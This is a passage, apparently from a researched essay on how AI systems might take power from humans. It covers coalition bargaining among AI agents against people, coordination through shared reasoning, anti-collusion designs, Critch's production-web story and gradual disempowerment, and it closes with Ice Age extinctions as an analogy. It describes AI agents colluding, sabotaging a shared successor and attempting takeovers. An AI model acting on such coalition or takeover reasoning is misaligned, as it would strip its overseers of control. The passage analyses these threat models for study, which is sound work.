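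Agents could still find it difficult to agree on the terms of a merger. Suppose one agent wants as many forests as possible, another wants as many lakes as possible, and a unit of resources makes one of either. They build a successor that maximizes a weighted sum in which each forest is worth 0.6 and each lake 0.4. With 100 units, it would make 100 forests and no lakes. The second agent would do better to insist on a fixed share of the resources, such as 40 units for lakes. A weighted sum would produce some of both if each additional forest or lake mattered less than the one before. Merging therefore doesn't remove the need to bargain, and an agent that misjudged the terms could permanently lose everything.

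Timing is another obstacle, because Ruthenis accepts that the agents could not build their successor while humans were still in charge. They would have to defeat humans first and merge afterwards, and in between, each agent might try to sabotage the successor for its own benefit. Ruthenis replies that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that superintelligent agents would surely do as well. Cryptographic methods might also let the agents approve the successor only if it had the values they had agreed on. This is plausible for agents far more capable than people, but it assumes that they would have solved the problem of specifying an AI system's values, which human researchers have not solved.

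Binding promises would change the results of the coalition examples, but not always against humans.

| Power of the AI agents (humans have 6) | Nobody can make binding promises | Only AI agents can, and only to one another | Everyone can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | The three AI agents | The three AI agents | Humans and the 4-unit agent |
| 3, 4 and 8 | Humans with the 3-unit and 4-unit agents | The 3-unit and 8-unit agents | The 3-unit and 8-unit agents |

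Once members can trust one another, a coalition no longer has to be balanced, and the winning coalition with the least total power forms. In the first row, humans gain if they can make promises too, because they and the 4-unit agent can win with only 10 units between them, which gives the agent 40 percent of the power instead of the 33 percent it would get alongside the other AI agents. In the second row, humans lose their place once the 8-unit agent can make a binding promise to the 3-unit agent, even if humans can make promises too. In these examples, humans sometimes benefit from being able to make and receive promises, but never from better promises among AI agents.

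That gives humans a reason to develop ways to make credible promises to AI systems before AI systems have better ways to make them to each other. Ruthenis thinks this would achieve little with superintelligent agents. Any one of them could teach humans to verify a deal, but each benefits from having fewer partners, and humans might be unable to tell real instructions from false ones.

### Agreeing without a conversation

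As Carlsmith noted, agents might coordinate without exchanging messages. Ruthenis argues for this on the grounds that good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, whereas bad reasoners go wrong in many different ways. Superintelligent agents that improved their reasoning independently would therefore come to think alike. Each could predict the others by examining itself, and would know that if it decided to join a conspiracy and share the gains fairly, the others would decide the same. Humans would be left out because they and the agents could not predict each other in this way.

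Ruthenis compares this to suspects under questioning. Two of them know each other so well that they give the same false alibi without having discussed it. A third, whom they barely know, gives a different alibi, and his looks like a lie even though the first two had nothing against him.

The argument relies on an unusual view of rational choice, often called logical decision theory, on which an agent should choose as though it were deciding for everyone who reasons the way it does. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma above, that the other player will either mirror this agent's choice or betray it regardless. Betraying then yields 1 in either case, while cooperating yields 3 if the other player mirrors and 0 if not, so on this view the agent should cooperate if the chance of mirroring is above one third. On more traditional theories, it should still betray, because its choice does not cause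 the other player's.

Even agents that accept the unusual view would need to be confident about many others at once. If a revolt needed ten participants, and one of them thought each of the other nine had an independent 90 percent chance of mirroring it, it would put the chance of all nine doing so at only 39 percent. Agents that agree about how to reason may also choose different actions because their goals or information differ. Barnett objects on more practical grounds that coordination is difficult mainly because groups have to synchronise their communication and effort without waste, and that a decision theory doesn't do this for them.

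Ruthenis thinks these mechanisms are plausible but unnecessary. He argues more simply that powerful parties often hate one another and still exploit weaker ones together, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. He imagines a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want. The tribesman offers each nation his help against the other. Between his meetings with them, the two nations meet many times to bargain over treaties and trade that matter far more to them than his offer. One of them eventually hints at the offer to gain an advantage in those talks. Its rival can then make a better offer, and the two nations reach a deal that leaves him worse off.

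This story needs only a difference in how well the parties can communicate, and AI agents that exchanged thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one would certainly have that. But a commenter on Ruthenis's post replied that the colonisers had not cooperated so well, since industrial nations fought each other and various tribes took one side or the other. The commenter also thought that AI systems with some concern for humans would naturally form a coalition around it, much as the Allies in the Second World War had democracy in common, whereas the Axis powers had allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. This comparison assumes that at least a few of the strongest AI systems have some concern for people, while Ruthenis's argument assumes that none does.

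### Keeping AI systems from colluding

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that humans can avoid much of this trouble by how they build and use AI systems. In his 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services rather than a few agents with their own plans. He also argued in the report that people can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent "oracles", systems that only answer questions.

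Drexler would have several different systems compete to propose solutions to a problem, and have other systems criticise the proposals. A deception would have to get past every critic, and any one of them could expose it, as with a plot among many agents. He would also use fixed copies of each system that keep no memory from one problem to the next, and tell each copy only what it needs for its task. Selfish players often keep a bargain because the other side could punish them next time, but a system that makes a single decision and remembers nothing lacks this reason to cooperate. A system that knows little beyond its task may also be unable to tell which other systems could be allies, or whether it is a good time to act.

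These measures would remove much of what a threshold game requires, since agents with no shared history would find it hard to form expectations about one another. They would do less against copies with a common goal, which may not need to bargain. To run a project for months, an AI system also needs to remember what it has done and understand the organisation around it, so companies that accept the risk of skipping these measures may get more work out of their systems than their competitors do. Drexler's claim is most convincing for systems that people consult one question at a time, and much less convincing for long-running agents with broad responsibilities.

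Yudkowsky's other objection to using AI systems to catch one another's deceptions is that the systems doing this have to think about minds, opponents and lies. He would consider it safer, though still not safe, to build an AI system that thinks about a narrow technical subject and attach an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. His objection applies more to the AI critics Drexler proposes than to the limits on memory and information, which teach a system nothing about deceiving people.

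Hendrycks takes almost the opposite approach and would help AI agents to cooperate. He proposes an AI "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a sovereign power that keeps the peace. Many AI agents, with human help, would band together to stop any one agent from taking too much power. He models this on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Human bands combine against would-be tyrants, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one, whereas a strong male capuchin monkey can dominate his group.

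The coalition of humans and the two weaker agents against the 8-unit agent is a small Leviathan. It would fail if the strongest agent had more than 13 units. Hendrycks acknowledges this limit and notes that resources are often extremely concentrated, citing eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of the world's population. If power among AI systems were that unequal, one agent could have more power than the rest combined. It may also be hard to find anything that works against a robust AI system the way weapons work against people.

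The more serious problem is that a reverse dominance hierarchy restrains whoever is strongest, which could be humans. If AI agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 units and humans have 6, the same behaviour produces a coalition against humans. Hendrycks writes that helping AI systems to cooperate would be catastrophic if they decided to collude against people, so the Leviathan could not be fully independent of humans. He looks for a relationship like that between corals and the algae inside them, in which the algae receive shelter and give up as much as 90 percent of the organic material they make. Humans have little to offer advanced AI systems in return, so he suggests designing the systems to need human wellbeing in order to function. He expects competition to erode this dependence eventually, but thinks it might help for a while. Overall, he judges that a group of AI systems with differing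 goals would plausibly be less risky than a single very powerful one.

### Which premises decide the dispute

Much of the argument about AI coalitions is about when humans will lose power. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis mostly discuss agents far more capable than people, which might well be able to verify one another's promises or predict one another's choices. Barnett expects the ability to coordinate to grow gradually. He thinks humans will probably hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do, which would leave the problem of perfect cooperation among superintelligences to later and smarter decision-makers. Hanson's doubts about a merger likewise concern systems that work for many competing organisations. Both descriptions could be accurate, but for different decades.

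Barnett's timing is less reassuring because a takeover wouldn't require perfect cooperation. Human conspirators have carried out coups with ordinary abilities and despite considerable mutual distrust, and in the example with 3, 4 and 5 units the AI agents exclude humans without any special way of making promises. Gradual progress would give humans more warning, but they might not act on it. An agent that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model next year also can't wait for the safest moment, and might attempt a takeover with too few allies. That would be dangerous, but it would also alert humans while they could still respond.

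The premise that all the powerful AI systems are indifferent to humans probably matters more than any of the mechanisms. If it is true, humans have to offer every ally something in return for its support, and AI agents can often offer one another more. If even one strong agent reliably prefers human control, it can report plots and check promises that humans cannot check themselves. If the 8-unit agent in the example prefers human control, it and the humans together have 14 of the 21 units, and the other two agents cannot win, whatever they promise each other.

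## Arguments that humans could lose control through competition alone

Humans might lose control even without the kind of agents found in models of AI coalitions, which want power and must decide whether to seek it together. Companies and governments could hand work to AI systems because their rivals were doing so, and each handover could make sense to the people who chose it. Eventually people might no longer run the economy or the state, and monitoring the AI systems for signs of a plot would have given no warning.

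### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch named the kind of process that could lead to humans losing control. A process is robust if it tends to reach the same result even after a disturbance. It is agent-agnostic if the result depends little on which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but they can change places with the people at the back and the group will still arrive. It may be easier to keep one member away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that member alone.

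Critch thinks a robust process probably contains a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat does for room temperature. Competition can act as this loop in a market. Suppose ten companies each hold a tenth of a market and one refuses on principle to automate. If automation lets the other nine charge less, they take its customers, and the market ends up as automated as if the company had automated too. The result would be the same if the company were closed down. A rule that bound all ten would work differently, because no company could then gain by automating first.

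War can work in a similar way. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response to an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers read the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone, because the mutual threat is the same. But real officers may matter more than the story suggests. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Few processes are completely agent-agnostic, and replacing people with machines can remove the participants most likely to refuse.

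### The production web

In Critch's main story, the economy gradually stops needing people. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that advises managers. The software reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes.

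The software spreads to nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that automate little fall behind. The mostly automated ones negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together these companies form a "production web", which can keep running without outside input.

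One company then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so governments lose the records they would need to audit the companies. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers were harmed.

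Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humans die out.

Critch tells the story four times with different details.

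| Version | What companies automate first | Why human oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon human-run banks, and governments lose track of them |
| 1b | Software engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business |
| 1d | Negotiation between businesses | Organisations run by software grow within months and win public support with free houses and food |

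Comparing the versions shows which details do not matter to the story. But the versions are not independent evidence that a real economy would end the same way, because Critch wrote all four endings. One commenter on the post objected that the story assumes companies nearly always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation.

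### What happens to the profits

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected that competition explains why companies produce a lot but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI systems did what its shareholders wanted could also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, and it would pass the gains to the shareholders. If food or oxygen became scarce, its systems would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to build factories. An aligned chief executive would warn the board about where things were heading. Christiano concluded that Critch's story depends on AI systems being misaligned in the ordinary sense.

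He accepted that owners who reinvest more will grow richer relative to owners who spend more, but he expected this to happen very slowly. He imagined saving 95 percent of his income in a world where the average was 99 percent, and estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, his share would fall by only about 31 percent, and he would end up roughly 6,900 times richer than he began.

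Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because competitors have already made the same change. Every board would prefer that all of them keep the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would leave its company slower than its competitors. Critch called this a failure of bargaining between companies.

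He also pointed out that small imperfections can accumulate. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Alignment would decay like this only if the errors all pushed in a similar direction and nobody corrected them, which is more likely once the meetings have stopped.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Much of the disagreement here is about words, since both men thought such systems would be dangerous. Christiano would mainly try to fix the systems, while Critch thought additional researchers could do more good by helping companies and countries agree not to race.

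People still disagree about how much it costs a company to protect human interests. Suppose companies that protect those interests and companies that ignore them each start with half the economy, and the second group grows by 30 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of the protective companies | Their share after 10 years | Their share after 30 years | Their growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 48% | 44% | About 2,100-fold |
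| 25% | 40% | 24% | About 800-fold |
| 20% | 31% | 8% | About 240-fold |

Christiano's view fits the first row, because an AI system that only hands its profits to people at the end loses very little speed. Critch's view is closer to the last row, because a company that waits hours or weeks for people to consider each decision could grow much more slowly than one that decides in seconds. How much growth a company loses by protecting people's interests therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can be trusted to do so without people checking their work. Even in the last row, the protective companies become enormously richer, but they could have trouble buying land and energy, whose supply might not grow nearly as fast.

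Critch also warned that the most production-minded parts of rival companies or countries might cooperate with one another better than their owners do. Christiano questioned this, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese manufacturers would lose ground to one that charged for them. His objection seems right for ordinary trade, since the competition that drives the production web also hurts companies that leave profits to others.

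Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thought governments could stop the process. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined yearly output of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that unregulated competition was likely to kill them too. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 percent at most.

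Critch's story therefore gives little reason to expect disaster from well-aligned AI systems. It does explain why companies might knowingly use poorly aligned ones, and why persuading one company to stop might achieve almost nothing.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition might also make AI systems more selfish over time. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes.

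The first condition is variation, which AI systems will probably have because companies and armies want different things from them. The second is retention, meaning that new systems resemble earlier ones. This happens when developers copy or adapt old models, and even when they train a new model from scratch using the same data and methods. The third is a difference in fitness, so that some variants spread faster than others. For example, one company might forbid its agents to break the law, while another only tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, and if they earn more, other companies will copy them.

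Suppose 1 percent of all agents belong to a variant that spreads 10 percent faster than the rest each generation. The variant becomes the majority after 49 generations, which is about four years if companies replace their agents every month. If it spreads only 1 percent faster, it needs 462 generations, or more than 38 years. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually last minutes, in which case even a tiny advantage would matter.

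He bases the general argument on the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average over one generation. If copying is exact, the change is Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *z* is an agent's trait value, *w* is its number of successors, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is zero if all agents have the same trait value or if the trait doesn't affect how many successors they have, so the average doesn't change without variation and differences in fitness. Retention matters because copying is inexact in practice. If developers drew each new generation at random from the original mix, a further term in the full equation would cancel any gain.

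These conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not that those traits will be bad for people. In Hendrycks's own example, better web browsers replaced Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure. For selection to favour harmful AI systems, harmful behaviour has to help a system compete, and the people choosing between systems have to miss it or tolerate it. Hendrycks argues that this can be expected at least some of the time, because a system can spread by merely appearing useful. He also expects AI systems to take over the design of their successors, which would reduce the effect of human preferences on what spreads.

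Humans could weaken any of the three conditions. They could reduce differences in fitness by fining companies whose agents break the law, provided they catch enough violators. Variation would fall if one careful developer supplied nearly all advanced AI, but this would bring back the danger of a single dominant system. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

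### Institutions that no longer need people

Critch and Christiano argued mainly about companies and their owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also simply by being necessary, since no economy or state has ever worked without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an advanced society without it.

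| Institution | Why it has needed people | What AI systems could do instead | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and buy most of the goods | Work, invest and choose suppliers | Wages, and influence over what companies produce |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people | Create, select and pass on ideas | Protection against ideas that ruin the people who hold them |
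| State | Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Produce taxable wealth, administer laws and keep order | Influence over governments, including the power to refuse orders or revolt |

In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and the people who buy it earn their money by working too. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. If AI systems could do almost every job better and more cheaply, there might be no other tasks for people to move to, and most people would lose the income that lets them influence what companies make.

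The warning signs could be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI systems to take over, which would make employers depend on AI sooner.

The argument about culture is that AI systems could keep a harmful movement going after it had ruined its human members. Harmful ideas have always needed living followers, so a movement that destroyed its own community usually disappeared with it. AI systems could also test many more versions of a movement's message to find the most persuasive. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, the text entered the training data of later models, and several unrelated models can now easily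 imitate it.

The nearest historical comparison for states is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less answerable to them. But even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers and police officers who will obey. A government with AI security forces might need very few of them and could break up a protest before it grew.

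Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not correct failing ones, because influence between institutions can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Fixing one problem may also create another elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

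Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses can pay more for land, energy and raw materials. Either could happen without an AI system seeking power or disobeying its instructions.

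### Whether people would give up their own power

A critic in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that powerful people would let themselves lose control. Shareholders, directors and ministers all want to keep their positions. If they had AI systems that were really aligned with them, they could ask whether a proposed reform would eventually make them lose control, and reject it if so. They would not need to coordinate with anyone or care about humanity. The critic agreed that the world is full of corruption and waste but saw no reason for these to transfer power from people to something non-human.

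A defender of the paper replied that even presidents and chief executives have less freedom than this suggests. They partly serve the institutions they lead, and those who stop doing so may lose their jobs. AI advisers might also answer to the institution. If someone asked such an adviser how to weaken a government that had become too powerful, it might agree that the danger was real but say that the law forbade it to help.

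Another defender proposed a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its humans must be sure to stay in charge. The first team wins, but its humans may have lost control. The critic asked why both teams could not survive. If the losing team can survive, people can accept slower growth in return for keeping control. The model fits a war for survival better than it fits competition for customers.

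The same defender imagined an aligned AI system that offers to build a successor. The successor would let its owner beat the competition and would have a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner facing ruin might well accept. If each successor made the same offer with the same odds, the chance that all of them were aligned would fall below half by the seventh successor.

The critic's argument is most convincing for people who already have a great deal of power, and much less so for everyone else. If a few thousand owners used obedient AI systems to run the world, nearly all other humans would still have lost their influence. The historical evidence is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its property. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and many stayed rich. Modern welfare states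 also spend heavily on retired people, although those people have votes and working relatives.

The argument could be tested, at least partly. If it is correct, governments should become less responsive as a smaller share of their revenue comes from ordinary workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. These figures could show that people were becoming less necessary, but it would be harder to show that they were losing influence as a result.

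Critch became more pessimistic about the general danger. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which he estimated a 50 percent chance that humans would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. His estimate is a personal judgement and depends on premises that his critics dispute.

### Whose advantage it would be

If humans lose control without any AI system seeking power, the outcome does not fit any of Carlsmith's four kinds of DSA, not even a correlation DSA. In this case, people lose influence while the AI systems do their jobs.

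It is also unclear which AI systems would benefit. Companies that replace a human manager with a model to stay competitive will replace that model when a better one appears. An economy that served neither people nor any particular AI system would have no obvious winner, so calling it "an advantage of the AIs" would be misleading. The phrase also suggests an enemy to watch or negotiate with. Blocking secret messages between AI systems would not stop a board from cancelling its meetings and leaving decisions to AI, but a tax, a treaty or a rule that applied to every company might. Talking about an advantage of the AIs also hides the difference between a world that nobody controls and one that a few people control through AI.

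If humans gradually lost influence, AI systems could gain a collective advantage without anyone intending it. Suppose humans have 40 units of power and five AI agents have 12 each, and that 30 of the human units come from work, taxes and military service. If machines took over all three, humans would have 10 units left. Each agent would then have more power than humanity, even if it had gained none and done nothing hostile.

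In Critch's fastest version of the production web, humans lose control through more than competition, because the systems also seek power and, by the end, coordinate. Organisations run by software secretly operate news sites to influence companies, and armed drones visit heads of state to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons. Three of the organisations later agree to divide the Earth between them.

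## Ice Age extinctions as a case of dominance without coordination

Critch's production web is fictional, but separate groups with no common plan may already have wiped out other populations on a very large scale. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals died out. Many researchers mainly blame human hunters, who lived in scattered bands and could not have planned anything across a continent. Others blame changes in climate, or climate and people together. The extinctions are weaker evidence about AI to the extent that people did not cause them.

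### What died out, and when

Biologists call large animals megafauna, usually setting the minimum weight between 10 and 45 kg. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among those that disappeared. Few small mammals, plants or sea animals died out in the same period. According to Svenning and colleagues, no other extinction in the last 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals.

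*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 mammal species of at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table below gives the paper's count for each continent. The shares of genera (groups of closely related species) are less reliable because they come from a Spanish news article, OKdiario's *La ciencia cree haber resuelto el enigma*.

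| Continent | Species lost | Genera lost | When the animals died out | When modern humans arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | 8 (no total given) | Gradually, over a long period | They evolved there |
| Asia | 38 | 24 of 46 (52%) | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | By 45,000 years ago in northern Siberia |
| Europe | 19 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | By 45,000 years ago north of the Alps |
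| Australia and New Guinea | 26 | 23 of 24 (96%) | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Between 72,000 and 44,000 years ago |
| North America | 43 | 45 of 61 (74%) | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | About 15,000 years ago, though some researchers argue for earlier dates |
| South America | 62 | 59 of 71 (83%) | As in North America | About 15,000 years ago |

Europe and North America appear to have lost more genera than species because the two counts use different lists. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* (2025) reports similar losses in Australia, where nearly 90 percent of land species over 44 kg were gone by about 46,000 years ago.

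Islands generally lost their large animals later, often soon after people reached them. Madagascar's disappeared about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago, long after the last Ice Age ended.

### What dated remains can show

Radiocarbon dating works on bones up to about 50,000 years old. Researchers date as many remains as they can, then compare the youngest bones of an extinct species with the oldest traces of people. They almost never find the last animal or the first campsite, so a species usually seems to have disappeared earlier than it did, and people seem to have arrived later than they did.

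These gaps can make a sudden extinction look gradual. North America lost up to 35 genera, and 19 of them have left no dated remains from the very end of the Ice Age. *Synchronous extinction of North America's Pleistocene mammals* (2009) calculated that the small number of samples could explain this, and concluded that all the lost genera may have disappeared between 12,000 and 10,000 radiocarbon years ago.

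Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated people arriving on a continent and hunting one species to extinction. He drew 30 dated samples each of the animals' bones and the people's campsites. The youngest bone was typically 58 years older than the true extinction, and the oldest campsite was 486 years younger than the true arrival. In more than half of the runs, the animals seemed to have died out before anyone arrived, although they had lived alongside people for over 500 years. Dates that place an extinction before human arrival are therefore weak evidence that people did not cause it. But Surovell assumed that hunting caused the extinction, so his results do not show that it did.

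In Australia the overlap seems to have been much longer. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed 659 fossil ages and estimated that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. It found no link between the extinctions and dry or unstable climate. If people were responsible, the process lasted for several hundred human generations.

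Lake mud holds another kind of evidence: the spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters. A fall in the number of spores suggests a fall in the number of animals. Svenning and colleagues cite records from eastern North America in which spores decline before a sharp cooling that some researchers have blamed for the extinctions, and an Australian record in which they decline 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

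Direct evidence of hunting is scarcer. Australia has no accepted kill sites. One possible piece of evidence was a cut on the shinbone of an extinct kangaroo, but *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) concluded that someone made the cut after the bone had dried out or, more likely, fossilized.

Researchers still disagree about the Americas too. In July 2026 The Insider's *Первые американцы специализировались на охоте исключительно на травоядную мегафауну* reported on a study of about fifty early American sites, where plant-eaters weighing over a tonne supplied more than 99 percent of the edible meat. Chemical traces in one boy's remains suggested that megafauna had provided almost 96 percent of his protein. The same month, Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* reported on a study arguing that stone tools found beside such animals may be signs of scavenging as well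 as hunting. The two findings are compatible, since evidence that people ate these animals does not show whether they hunted or scavenged them.

### Climate or people

One way to separate the two causes is to compare places where the climate changed a lot with places where it changed little. Sandom and colleagues did this for 229 regions, which they also sorted by human history: sub-Saharan Africa, where humans and their extinct relatives evolved; most of Eurasia, where those relatives lived before modern humans arrived; and Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first humans to arrive.

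Human history alone accounted for 64 percent of the variation in how many species each region lost. The best model using only climate accounted for 20 percent. The climate changed by similar amounts in southern Africa and South America, yet Uruguay lost 78 percent of its large mammals and no region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent. California lost 53 percent even though its climate stayed fairly stable. Climate seemed to matter only in Eurasia.

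The 64 percent is less decisive than it looks, because the human-history groups largely follow the continents. Any other difference between Africa and both Australia and the Americas would be counted as an effect of people. Islands help with this problem, since people reached them at many different times and extinctions generally followed.

Svenning and colleagues make another argument against climate as the cause. Large animals survived earlier ice ages that were at least as severe. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until about 10,000 years ago. This makes climate unlikely to be the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out that climate and people together caused extinctions that neither could have caused alone, because there were no modern humans during earlier ice ages.

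*Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared the timing of extinctions on five landmasses and found that models with both human arrival and climate fitted best. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* also found signs of a joint effect. Sandom and colleagues reply that a joint effect should have been strongest where animals had never met people, but they found no effect of climate in those places.

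The case for climate as a cause of the extinctions is strongest in the far north. Models show the woolly mammoth's suitable territory shrinking sharply as the world warmed. But these models estimate what a species needs from where its bones have been found. If hunters had already eliminated mammoths from warmer areas, the models would wrongly classify those areas as unsuitable.

Researchers can also estimate past population sizes from the genomes of living animals. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent, and in a small population the two copies tend to be more alike because the parents share recent ancestors. Comparing the copies gives a rough history of how many animals were breeding. Svenning and colleagues describe an analysis of 139 surviving large mammal species. More than 90 percent had declined strongly, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and none had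 clearly increased. Larger species declined more, and human expansion explained the pattern much better than climate did. However, the estimates are indirect, and changes in how herds mixed can look like changes in population size.

### How slow breeders disappear

A few hunters with spears could have killed off whole species without killing many animals each year, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose 10,000 giant plant-eaters share a region with 60 bands of hunters. At best, births exceed natural deaths by 2 percent of the herd each year. If the bands together kill 3 percent a year, the herd shrinks by 1 percent a year.

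| Years of hunting | Animals left | Kills by an average band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5 a year |
| 20 | 8,180 | 4 a year |
| 100 | 3,660 | About 2 a year |
| 300 | 490 | 1 every 4 years |
| 500 | 66 | 1 every 30 years |
| 916 | 1 | None |

Someone who hunted for 20 years and met 50 animals in the first season would meet about 41 in the last. Droughts and good years could easily hide such a decline. The hunter's grandchildren would think of a smaller herd as normal, and a bad winter might kill the last few dozen animals centuries before hunters would have. A deer population that can grow by 20 percent a year could replace the same 3 percent loss without difficulty.

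The example assumes that the animals always breed at their best rate. This favors the animals, because a crowded herd would have less food and would shrink faster at first. The example also assumes that hunters keep killing the same share of the herd as it shrinks, which they could do only if they had other food. Hunters who depended on one species would starve as it disappeared, and the surviving animals might then recover.

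The ecologist John Alroy's simulation of North America produced a similar timescale. In a university press release, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich 2001), Alroy says that the extinctions took about 1,000 years and that people did not realise what was happening until it was too late. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, the simulation assumed slow human population growth and only light hunting, and correctly predicted the fate of 32 of 41 species. That is a good result, although simply predicting that the biggest species would die out might also do well.

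Surovell's simulation ends more abruptly. The number of animals next year is

*A* + *rA*(1 − *A*/*K*) − *hH*,

where *A* is the number now, *r* the maximum growth rate, *K* the number the land can support, *H* the number of people, and *h* the kills per person. He models a camel-sized animal with *r* at 14 percent and *K* at 100,000. A hundred people arrive, grow in number by at most 1 percent a year towards a limit of 10,000, and kill 0.75 animals each per year.

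Such a herd grows fastest at half its full size, when it adds 0.14 × 50,000 × 0.5 = 3,500 animals a year. About 4,700 people kill that many a year, and the human population passes that size after roughly 450 years. The herd still has about 77,000 animals after 400 years and about 50,000 after 480, but it loses this remaining half in about 35 years, and the last animal dies in year 514. Hunters would surely notice this collapse, but a single band could do almost nothing about it.

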